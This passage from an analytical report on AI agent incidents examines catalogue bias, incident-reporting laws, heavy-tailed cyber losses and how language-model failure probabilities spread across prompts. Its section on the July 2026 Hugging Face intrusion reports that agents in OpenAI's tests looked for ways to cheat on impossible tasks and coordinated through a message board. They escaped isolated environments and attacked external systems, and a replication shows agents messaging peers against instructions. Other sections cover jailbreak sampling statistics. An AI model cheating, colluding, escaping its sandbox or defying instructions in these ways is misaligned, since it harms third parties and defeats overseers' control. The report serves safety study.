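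Like prompt injection, goal overreach and wrong targets each come mainly from one kind of source. Of the 27 cases of goal overreach, 21 happened in vendors' evaluation environments, and of the 25 incidents with a wrong target, 23 caused harm in real use. If researchers had published half as many demonstrations of prompt injection, it would account for 27% of the catalogue instead of 41%, although the risk would be the same.

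The root causes are judgements, and another labeller would assign some of them differently. When a third model relabelled the 72 incidents without access to the first labels, its root cause matched the original for only 55. Its labels for whether there was an attacker matched more often, in 66 incidents. Even if all six mismatches were incidents first labelled as having no attacker, both sets of labels would still show no attacker in 56 of the 72.

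Benchmarks can have the same bias as the demonstrations. *The Agent Incident Registry* compares its records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 agent tests that all plant an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. The Registry contains 92 failures that involved no adversary. InjecAgent does not test for this kind of failure, such as an agent deleting the wrong database by mistake.

### How the leading causes changed between 2025 and 2026

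In 2025, 13 of the 63 eligible incidents in ROGUE-AI had no attacker, or about one a month. In the first ten months of 2026, 77 of 136 had no attacker, or nearly eight a month. Incidents with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Their share of all incidents fell from about four-fifths to 43%, so a developer relying on the 2025 incidents would have overestimated the share involving attackers in 2026.

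Some of the change may come from reporting. The catalogue's totals imply that about 27 of the 90 incidents without an attacker came from vendors' evaluations, and vendors decide how much of that work to publish. Web searches in 2026 may also have found recent stories more easily than older ones. Still, people have been giving agents more work and wider access, so accidents have probably increased at least somewhat.

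Either way, the theory of testing and fixing assumes that each failure mode occurs at a stable rate, and these counts show no sign of that. A list of one year's common causes may describe the next year's incidents poorly, even if incidents are equally concentrated in both years.

### Removing the most active sources

The Agent Incident Registry can be used to measure how much a few prolific reporters affect the totals. Its main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action itself. Of these, 81 (24%) involved harm to a real person or organisation.

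The largest source, a website run by an independent security researcher, supplied 75 records, none of which involved real harm. Excluding them raises the share of records with real harm to 31%. The ten largest sources supplied 170 records, just over half of the total, and only 14 of those involved real harm. Excluding all ten sources raises the share to 40%.

The 40% is no better an estimate of the true share than the 24%, because removing the largest sources only shows how much the result depends on them. It depends on them because the rate of real harm differs widely between the Registry's classes of disclosure. Real harm occurred in 3 of the 242 records that are reported vulnerabilities or research demonstrations, and in 78 of the other 94, which are attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary. The 24% therefore mainly reflects how many researchers' findings the curators collected.

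The same mixture can exaggerate the link between autonomy and harm. The share of records with real harm is 8% for simple assistants and 54% for fully autonomous agents, but 76 of the 83 records about assistants are vulnerabilities or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. The Registry's adjusted figures, which use the full catalogue and give each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosures, are 42% for assistants and 45% for agents. Autonomy may well increase risk, but these records can't establish it.

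The Registry and ROGUE-AI also differ in how often incidents involved an adversary. Of the Registry's 81 records with real harm, 34 (42%) had no adversary, compared with 62 of 72 (86%) in ROGUE-AI. One likely reason is that ROGUE-AI leaves out malicious owners, while the Registry includes the misuse of agents. ROGUE-AI also counts ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately, but adding them to the 72 would only lower its share without an adversary to 76%. Accidents seem to cause a large part of the reported harm from agents, but the exact proportion depends on what a catalogue counts.

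### What missing usage counts rule out

None of the four records shows how often people used the products. The number of recorded incidents from a given cause is roughly

sessions × incidents per session × chance that someone records an incident

and the records give only the product of the three. Coding agents have 67 incidents in ROGUE-AI and cloud-operations agents have two. If people ran a billion sessions with the first kind and ten million with the second, the second kind would have an incident rate three times as high. These session counts are invented, but nobody has published real ones that would settle the comparison.

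For the same reason, incident counts can't be used to rank vendors by safety. ROGUE-AI links 53 incidents to Anthropic's products, 50 to OpenAI's and 22 to Google's. Wang and colleagues think these counts probably reflect the size and openness of each company's user base. Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals also include incidents from their own evaluations, so a company that tests its models and publishes the results can look less safe than one that does neither.

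Trends in incident counts are also hard to interpret without usage data. Monthly incidents without an attacker rose about sevenfold between 2025 and 2026. If the number of agent sessions also rose sevenfold, the average session was as safe as before, even though total harm grew.

Comparing causes within one product is easier because they share the same number of sessions, but the chance that someone records an incident can still differ between causes. The owner of a deleted database usually finds out within hours, while a person whose agent has sent private data to a stranger may never know. ROGUE-AI has 23 harmful incidents in the wild with a wrong target and 2 with prompt injection. If victims were about 12 times as likely to notice and report the first kind, the two would be equally common. A difference that large in noticing and reporting is quite possible, so the records are good evidence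 that accidents matter but much weaker evidence that prompt injection does not.

Public records also cannot show how well safeguards work. In 390 of the Registry's 487 records, the sources contain no information on how any safeguard performed, and people seldom report accidents that a safeguard prevented. To estimate how much harm a design practice prevents, researchers need an experiment or logs that include the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

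A company can avoid some of these limits by using its own data, because it knows how many sessions it ran. Its automatic monitors will still miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The company learns of some failures only when a user complains.

### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reporting could reduce the bias towards whatever journalists and researchers find interesting, but the current laws cover only a narrow range of events. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", but not near misses. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents, such as serious harm to property or violations of fundamental rights.

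California's law, known as SB 53, applies to the developers of the most advanced models and not to every business that builds a product on them. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, a developer must report four kinds of event:

- access to or theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- a loss of control that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that materially increases catastrophic risk

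The developer normally has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced models that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

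These triggers can miss even well-known incidents. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to a hack by OpenAI's agents, presumably the attack on Hugging Face. California may widen the rules. In September 2026, the governor ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on expanded incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

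No public data set of reports filed under these laws appears to exist yet, and any future one will have its own bias. *The Agent Incident Registry* cites a public database of data breaches whose maintainers warn that legal reporting requirements skew it towards the organisations that have to report. Reports under SB 53 would similarly favour rare catastrophes at a few large companies. Most of the harm that ROGUE-AI records in the wild is more ordinary, and a booking agent's deletion of a $700,000 database would meet none of California's four conditions.

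## Whether a few incidents account for most of the harm

To tell whether a few incidents do most of the damage, researchers need to know how much damage each one did, not just how many there were. Such figures are scarce for LLM applications. The closest evidence comes from data breaches and other cyber losses, which often involve the same kinds of databases and permissions.

### How the tail exponent determines concentration

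In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an incident's loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss and α is the tail exponent. If x is ten times as large, losses above it are ten times as rare when α is 1 and 100 times as rare when α is 2, so a smaller exponent means a heavier tail.

If a fraction u of incidents cost more than a given incident, that incident costs m·u^(−1/α). Adding up these costs over the most expensive fraction q of incidents, and dividing by the sum over all incidents, gives their share of the total:

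q^(1 − 1/α)

This works for any α above 1. When α is 1.16, the top 20% of incidents account for 0.2^0.138, or about 80% of the total, which is the 80:20 rule. When α is 2, they account for 0.2^0.5, or about 45%.

As α gets closer to 1, even a tiny fraction of incidents can account for nearly all the harm, and past averages become less reliable for predicting future losses. Halving the typical error in an average takes four times as many observations when the variance is finite, but about 150 times as many when α is 1.16. A team with 100 recorded incidents has only about a 10% chance of having seen one from the worst 0.1%. Its average will usually be too low until a single extreme incident makes it far too high.

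If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average loss is infinite, so the formula fails. Real losses have a limit, since a breach can't expose more records than exist, but the average tends to keep rising with more incidents until losses come near that limit. With α at 0.7, the total is on average only about 3.3 times the largest single loss, whether there have been a thousand incidents or a million.

### Exponents measured for breaches and cyber losses

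Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal records, mainly in the United States, between 2000 and 2008. For events involving more than about 70,000 records, they estimated the tail exponent α at 0.7 ± 0.1. The distribution looked the same for businesses, schools, government agencies and medical institutions. With an exponent that low, doubling the observation period multiplies the total number of stolen records by about 2.7 even if breaches become no more frequent or severe, so someone watching only the total would think the problem was getting worse.

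Two newer studies also found very heavy tails. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2022) analysed three large databases of cyber incidents, two of which include financial losses. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) studied events that hit several organisations at once. It used a language model to group more than 5,000 insurance claims into over 150 events, and measured each event by its number of victims, adjusted for the number of claims available from each year.

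| Study | Measure of size | Data | Tail exponent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Personal records | 956 breaches | 0.7 |
| Eling and colleagues | Records or accounts | Two databases | About 0.5 |
| Eling and colleagues | Money | 5,714 losses of any size | 0.75–0.78 |
| Eling and colleagues | Money | 2,659 losses above $100,000 | 1.06–1.10 |
| Henderson and colleagues | Victim organisations | Over 150 events | 0.74 |

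Most of these exponents are below 1, so the few largest events account for most of each total. The tails are heavier for the number of records exposed than for financial losses, probably because the cost per record falls as breaches get larger. Ranking incidents by number of victims would therefore make the financial harm look more concentrated than it is.

Henderson and colleagues also extrapolated their curve to events that have never happened. They estimate that an event 100 times as large as the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, would happen about once in 206 years and cost up to $200 billion. When they resampled their data, the standard deviation of the 206-year estimate was 621 years, so it gives very little guidance on how often to expect such an event.

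### Power law or log-normal

In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) examined 2,253 US data breaches made public between 2005 and 2015. They tried more than 20 distributions, and only the log-normal fitted the number of records per breach acceptably. A log-normal distribution is also heavy-tailed, but its average is finite, and very large values eventually become rare much faster than under a power law.

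The two results are compatible. Maillart and Sornette fitted only the large breaches, while Edwards and colleagues fitted all of them and say the power-law tail is indistinguishable from the tail of their log-normal curve. The log-normal fit was also imperfect for breaches of more than a million records. In the insurance data, Henderson and colleagues found a power law plausible but could not rule out a log-normal.

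Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* covers about 38,000 paid US cyber insurance claims for incidents between 2019 and 2025. Half cost more than $83,000, a tenth more than $920,000 and the top 2.5% more than $5 million. Verizon withholds the average but says it has seven figures, so it is at least $1 million.

These figures show that the losses are concentrated, whatever the exact shape of their distribution. The cheaper half of the claims cost at most $83,000 each and the next 40% at most $920,000, so together they add no more than $409,500 to the average. If the average is at least $1 million, the top tenth of claims must account for at least 59% of the total. The true share is probably much higher. If the losses follow a log-normal curve through the median and the $5 million mark, the top tenth accounts for about 79% of the total and the top 2.5% for about 55%. That curve has an average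 of only about $740,000, so the real losses are probably even more concentrated.

The choice of distribution matters much more for the rarest losses. A power law through the $920,000 and $5 million marks has an exponent of about 0.8 and predicts a loss above $500 million in roughly one claim in 1,700, compared with about one in 60,000 for the log-normal curve. It is hard to tell from claims data which curve fits the largest losses better, because policy limits cap some of the largest recorded losses.

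Past data can also understate how large a breach can be. The largest breach in the data that Edwards and colleagues used exposed 130 million records, and they estimated a 16% chance of another that large within three years. Eling and colleagues cite a 2017 news report that a 2013 breach at Yahoo involved nearly 3 billion accounts, about 23 times as many.

### Whether losses are growing

Edwards and colleagues found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over the ten years they studied. After correcting for late reporting, Eling and colleagues found that incidents were becoming more frequent. In their main database, an average of 182 days passed between an event and its first notice, and another 836 days before the event entered the database. The database therefore always undercounts incidents in the most recent years.

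Studies seem to disagree about whether the typical loss has grown. Eling and colleagues report a shift towards smaller losses, but Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) reports that the median rose 15-fold between 2008 and 2024, from $190,000 to almost $3 million. Both use the same commercial database, formerly called Advisen and now owned by Zywave. The starting dates explain part of the difference. Eling and colleagues compare losses up to 2003 with all later ones, while Cyentia's comparison starts in 2008. Within the later period, Eling and colleagues' figures also show the median rising, from $40,000 in 2006–2010 to $220,000 in 2016–2021.

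The studies agree more closely about the tail. Cyentia's figure for extreme losses rose only fivefold, to $32 million, so an extreme loss fell from about 34 times the median to about 11 times. Eling and colleagues found that the tail of financial losses had become lighter since about 2015, while the tail for records had become heavier.

In Verizon's claims, the median rose by 80% between 2019 and 2024, and the threshold for the top 2.5% slightly more than doubled. Inflation over the same period was about 23%. Large losses can therefore become much more expensive without making up a much larger share of the total, when smaller losses grow too.

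### What is known about the severity of AI incidents

For AI incidents, researchers mostly have severity ratings rather than measured amounts of harm. MIT's tracker, for example, uses a language model to rate the severity of each incident in ten categories of harm. Users can sort incidents by their highest rating, but they can't add the ratings up unless each level stands for a known amount of harm. Without those amounts, the ratings can't show how many minor incidents equal one catastrophic one, or what share of the harm the worst incidents cause.

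Raters also disagree with each other. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's ten-incident pilot, the two experts rated every incident in all ten categories, and their agreement, measured by a quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.31. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. By a common convention, 0.31 is only "fair", and the figure is uncertain because the sample is so small.

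As with the risk domains, several models agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but the experts had agreed little on severity. According to the repository, language models also tend to use only a narrow part of a rating scale, which could make severe incidents look more like ordinary ones.

*The Agent Incident Registry* has a field for financial loss, recorded in bands, but leaves it out of the analysis because too few sources gave this information. Analyzing only the records with amounts would probably have been misleading, since large losses are more likely to appear in court filings and news stories. Counting records can't show how concentrated the losses are either, because the Registry lists each event once, whatever its size.

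Company surveys provide dollar figures. IBM (2026) commissioned a study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. About one in five, or roughly 120, reported an attack on their AI models or applications. Fewer still can have contributed to the average loss from prompt injection, which IBM puts at $5.89 million. If AI losses are as heavy-tailed as other cyber losses, one or two organisations could account for most of that average. The average also doesn't show how the losses were divided.

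### Two large cases

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was large because so many agents took part. It arose in OpenAI's own testing, not in a customer product. Wang and colleagues write that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in supposedly isolated test environments. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat through an internal software repository and noticed other agents there. One agent opened a message board to ask for help. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face said that the agents reached internal datasets and service credentials and moved into several of its computing clusters over a weekend.

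Wang and colleagues tested how the coordination began. They ran 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers, half of them without a key they needed for their task. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted. In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted even though the prompt forbade messaging other workers. However, that run also included a sentence about scoring that did not come from the original incident. The experiment reproduces only the first step, because the escape that followed relied on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, which Wang and colleagues could not rebuild.

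Around January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images. The harm came from many separate requests, each of which could hurt a different person, rather than from one chain of actions by agents. The episode would be enormous if measured by the number of images or people shown, but a financial estimate would miss most of the harm to privacy and dignity.

The Grok case also shows that an event can be very large because a common failure repeats. A single restriction on sexualised images of real people would address all of those requests. At Hugging Face, by contrast, the damage depended on agents combining their efforts and escaping the test environment, so preventing isolated mistakes by single agents might not have been enough.

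### Whether large incidents share causes with common ones

Preventing most incidents will prevent most harm only if the very large incidents have largely the same causes as the common ones. Suppose that large incidents account for 80% of all harm, and that a few common causes account for 90% of the harm from smaller incidents. Fixes that remove 90% of the harm from those causes would remove 81% of all harm if the same causes also account for 90% of the harm from large incidents, but only 31% if they account for 20% of it.

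The best evidence for shared causes comes from Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020), which examined 103 extreme cyber losses between 2015 and 2019, totaling $18 billion with a median of $47 million. Attacks on credentials, such as password theft, appeared in 46 of the 103 events, or 45%. In Cyentia's 2025 study, attackers gained access through compromised credentials in 43% to 60% of all incidents over the previous decade. The two studies may define the category differently, but credential attacks seem to be about as common among extreme losses as among ordinary ones. Attackers also exploited known vulnerabilities with available fixes in 22 of the extreme events, and those 22 events cost about $8 billion.

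The breach studies support the same view. Edwards and colleagues tested whether large breaches came from a different process from small ones and rejected the idea. Maillart and Sornette inferred that once intruders are inside an organisation, taking many records is little harder than taking a few. In their data, the largest losses grew somewhat faster than the number of employees, so the amount of data within reach may matter more than how the intruder got in. But Edwards and colleagues found no significant link between a university's size and the size of its breaches.

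If size really is independent of cause, halving the number of incidents halves the expected harm when the average is finite. With a tail exponent of 0.7, which makes the average infinite, it cuts the typical total by about 63%, because fewer incidents also mean fewer chances of an extreme one.

But some causes of large losses are not typical. State-affiliated groups were behind a fifth of the extreme events and 43% of the losses, and one campaign, NotPetya, accounted for nearly 20% of the losses. An attacker with a government's resources may find another way in when a password doesn't work, so fixing a familiar weakness would not necessarily have prevented the loss. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined 50 of the largest incidents that spread to several organisations. Most began with an intrusion into the central firm's systems, but ransomware, though less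 common, caused the largest share of losses.

Similarly, attacks and serious bugs in widely used software made up only 2% of Verizon's claims, but the top 2.5% of those claims exceeded $100 million, compared with $5 million for the top 2.5% of claims in general. A company that depends on such software can't remove the flaw itself. If it addressed only the most frequent types of claim, it would remain exposed to some of the largest losses.

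The evidence is even thinner for LLM applications. IBM found that 92% of organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls for AI. Without a comparison to organisations that had no breaches, this figure doesn't show that missing controls were a shared cause. The Hugging Face intrusion appears to fit goal overreach, one of the more common root causes in Wang and colleagues' catalogue, but most incidents of that kind never spread to hundreds of agents. Goal overreach may explain why the agents left their task, but not why the incident was so large.

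Developers could test the inference directly by recording the cause and approximate loss of each incident, even if only to the nearest factor of ten, and comparing the causes of the most expensive incidents with those of the rest. One company would rarely have enough large incidents for this, so several would have to pool their records, as insurers did for Verizon's study.

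## How failure probability is spread over inputs

Besides studying past incidents, a developer can look for failures by sending a model each request many times and counting the bad answers. The counts show whether most failures come from a few requests that fail nearly every time or from thousands that each fail occasionally.

### What one answer per question misses

Most safety tests collect only one answer, or a few, to each question. Suppose that a request fails once in a million answers. A test with one answer has a one-in-a-million chance of revealing this, and a test with 1,000 answers has a chance of only 0.1%. Once users have sent the request ten million times, the chance of at least one failure is

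1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−10) ≈ 99.995%

and the expected number of failures is ten.

A test with no failures does little to rule out rare ones. If a request produces n good answers and no bad ones, its failure rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing at that confidence that a request fails less than once in a million answers would take about three million answers with no bad ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

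In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much a short test can miss. They sent 313 openly harmful requests to five models, 10,000 times each. For comparison, they recorded the single answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
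|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo 3 gave a harmful answer to one request in the one-answer test, but to 56 when it generated 10,000 answers to each request. Another 257 requests never produced a harmful answer, so most of them must fail very rarely or never. These are all small models, and ordinary users seldom make such requests, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use.

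These counts are very sensitive to mistakes by the program that judges the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000, a request that gets 10,000 safe answers has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. The judge in this study was probably better than that, because most requests to Olmo 3 produced no alarms. Cruder judges can be badly wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test of 50 harmful requests with 100 attempts each. A judge that checked only for the absence of refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as failures, while manual inspection put the share at about 42%.

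### Stable averages and hidden failures

A short test can still measure the average failure rate well. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) collected five answers to each of 5,694 prompts from the AIRBench safety benchmark, then another 150 answers to each prompt in a separate run.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
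| Unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 5 | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts that failed at least once in 150 | 1,554 | 290 |

The average failure rate barely changed, because chance results on thousands of prompts cancel out. But the number of prompts known to fail doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. A developer can therefore estimate how often a product fails from a few answers to each of many prompts, but needs many answers to each prompt to list the ones that fail.

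Failures were also strongly concentrated in a minority of prompts. Over 150 answers per prompt, 73% of the prompts never made Qwen fail, and 95% never made Gemma fail. If every prompt had made Qwen fail 7.5% of the time, practically all of them would have failed at least once in 150 answers, and about 1,840 would have failed at least once in the short run of five. Only 771 failed in the short run, and they produced an average of 2.8 unsafe answers out of five.

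Broadwater and Broadwater then tested whether the hidden failures were predictable. Using only the short run, they took the prompts that had not yet failed and ranked them by wording and meaning. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well. Failures therefore cluster by subject to some extent, and a developer who finds one should test similar requests. But most hidden failures were outside the top tenth.

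The individual labels are less reliable than the totals suggest. One of the researchers checked 200 answers without seeing the automatic judge's labels and agreed with the judge on 80% of them. About a fifth of the answers that the judge had called failures were acceptable to the researcher.

*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), an earlier study, found similar concentration when it tested four models, including GPT-4o, on about 225 prompts. In 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, none of three answers failed, and a small group of pairs accounted for most of the failures. Broadwater concluded that short tests underestimate the failure rate, but the larger study shows no such bias in the average.

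Broadwater also found that the estimates for most prompts settled after 20 to 50 answers. That is enough to measure only fairly common failures. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 answers has a 95% chance of producing no failures in 50, so its estimate would usually settle at zero.

### Why the average follows a power law

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again, so a developer also needs to know how risk grows with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains a puzzle about this growth, using existing data from repeated attempts to get versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 to answer 159 harmful requests.

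If each attempt on a request succeeds with a small probability p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is about e^(−pk), the same form as the chance that a failure mode stays hidden during testing. In the data, this chance fell exponentially with k for individual requests, but for most of the models its average over all requests fell much more slowly, as a power law proportional to k^(−b).

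The difference arises because p varies widely between requests. After k attempts, almost every request with p well above 1/k has produced a harmful answer, and almost every request with p well below 1/k has not. The fraction of requests that have not produced a harmful answer is therefore close to the fraction with p below about 1/k. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), that fraction is proportional to k^(−b).

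Schaeffer and colleagues prove this in both directions. If the density near zero is C·p^(b−1), then for large k the average chance that all attempts fail is approximately

C · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for any given b. Conversely, under mild technical conditions, an average that falls as k^(−b) implies a density of this form. They state the theorems for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly the same number once most requests have failed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives the same law by assuming that the probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

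Llama 3 8B was the exception. Its average fell faster than any power law because every request produced a harmful answer within the allowed number of attempts. It had no requests with probabilities near zero, which would have slowed the decline. The power law is therefore a sign that safety training partly worked, since it requires some requests that the model almost always refuses.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the probabilities range from 0 to 10%, with b = 0.3 and an average of 2.3%. If every request had the average probability, almost all of them would have produced a harmful answer after 1,000 attempts each. With the probabilities spread out, 23% of the requests would still have produced no harmful answer after 1,000 attempts, and 11% after 10,000.

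In the same example, if users make each request only once, failures come mostly from the requests most likely to fail. Half of the requests have a failure probability below 1%, but they cause only 5% of the failures. A quarter have a probability below 0.1% and cause 0.25%. These requests matter mainly when someone keeps trying, so an application that limits repeated attempts would keep an attacker closer to the position of an ordinary user.

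This pattern is milder than the heavy tails in the theory of testing and fixing, where rare failure modes can vastly outnumber common ones. When b is above zero, each tenfold drop in probability brings fewer requests than the one before. But the result describes a fixed list of requests, and real users and attackers keep sending new ones.

### Errors that repeat on the same questions

Some failures hardly depend on chance. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could plausibly lead to serious harm, delay or mismanagement if a doctor acted on them. Without reference material, the models chose one of these options 12.0% of the time on average.

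The 15 worst questions each misled between 52.9% and 97.1% of the models in this way. These questions made up 7.5% of the total but produced 374 of roughly 816 high-risk errors, or about 46%. That is strong concentration, but well short of an 80:20 split. If a developer could eliminate these errors on all 15 questions, the average high-risk error rate would fall from 12.0% to about 6.5%. The other 185 questions misled an average of 2.4 models each.

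Asking the same model again did little to reduce high-risk errors. In about two-thirds of these errors, the model consistently gave the same answer when sampled repeatedly. In a separate test with eight models, a majority vote over up to 20 answers reduced high-risk errors only from 9.4% to 9.1%. Voting among three different models was no better on average than using the best of the three. Without reference material, all three models in a group chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of the questions.

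Supplying the right information helped much more. When the models also received a short explanation written by clinicians, high-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. This is an upper limit on what reference material can achieve, because the clinicians knew the correct answers when they wrote the explanations. The rate was 9.6% for a more realistic system that searched Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, and 10.3% for one that searched in several steps.

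Missing information thus seems to be a shared cause of many different wrong answers, which suggests that one practice can prevent many failures. But the realistic searches removed only 14% to 20% of the high-risk errors. The study also used multiple-choice text questions, so its rates don't show how often such errors would occur in a hospital.

### Forecasting the worst request

A developer can measure the failure probability of queries in a test set, but real use will include far more queries, some of them more likely to cause a failure than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate the highest failure probability among them. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It then uses extreme quantiles of this probability, where Q(n) is the value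 that one query in n exceeds. Q(100,000) is therefore roughly the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries.

A test with 1,000 queries can't measure Q(100,000) directly. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the highest values in the test, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They first convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

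If the scores have a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of the fraction of queries above a score falls linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. For the original probabilities, the linear relationship means that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

Suppose that the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6) and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10^(−4). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast is that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. For 10,000 queries it would be about 2.7, which is a probability of one in 460, and for 100,000 queries the probability would be about one in 60. Data from a test with no observed failures can therefore be used to predict that some query in real use will fail regularly.

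Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries seeking dangerous chemical and biological information, with models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 generations. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal distribution to all the values of −log p, underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, evidently because the typical queries were a poor guide to the extreme ones.

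The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, those that missed by more than a factor of ten must typically have missed by a factor of more than 3,000.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would fail in more than half of its answers. In a test that used multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, with 100,000 system prompts in place of the queries, the method's average error for the worst prompt was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.

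All the forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. The experiments also covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while popular products receive billions.

Angell and colleagues made a related forecast from estimates of each request's chance of getting any harmful answer. They reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each, measured the risk for 30% of the rewordings and accurately predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. This was an easier test, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large and contained rewordings of the same requests. They also found that two requests with the same meaning can differ in failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a developer who blocks only the exact wording of a failed request may fix very little.

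The forecasting method has worked less well on newer models. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried it on eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real users' chatbot conversations. They measured risk as the probability that an answer began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, by 1.8 orders of magnitude in one example chosen to illustrate a large error.

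Schwarzer and Niekum show that random error in the method tends to make forecasts too high, so chance probably doesn't explain the eleven low ones. They may be low because the tail is heavier than the straight line implies, or because real use includes a rare kind of request that the test lacks. If one request in 1,000 belongs to an especially risky kind, a test of 100 requests has about a 10% chance of including one, while 10,000 requests in real use will include about ten. Extrapolating from the other requests can't show how risky that kind is.

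The largest of the eleven models has 32 billion parameters, and an offensive first word is a mild failure, so these results may not hold for the strongest models or for serious harm. They are still a good reason not to treat the 72% success rate as general. Schwarzer and Niekum found that further training can make a model's worst cases more predictable. On the toxic prompts, the training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 3.2 for the smallest Qwen3 model while barely changing the model's other behaviour.

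Better sampling may eventually reduce the need to extrapolate. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare failure, and reports that it is more efficient and reliable than sampling complete answers at random. The method reduces the computation needed to estimate the failure probability for a given request, but the developer still has to include the right requests.

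### Rates in real use

Companies with many users can count rare events in actual conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of severe distress. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* gives the main figures.

| Signs of | Users in a given week | Messages in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
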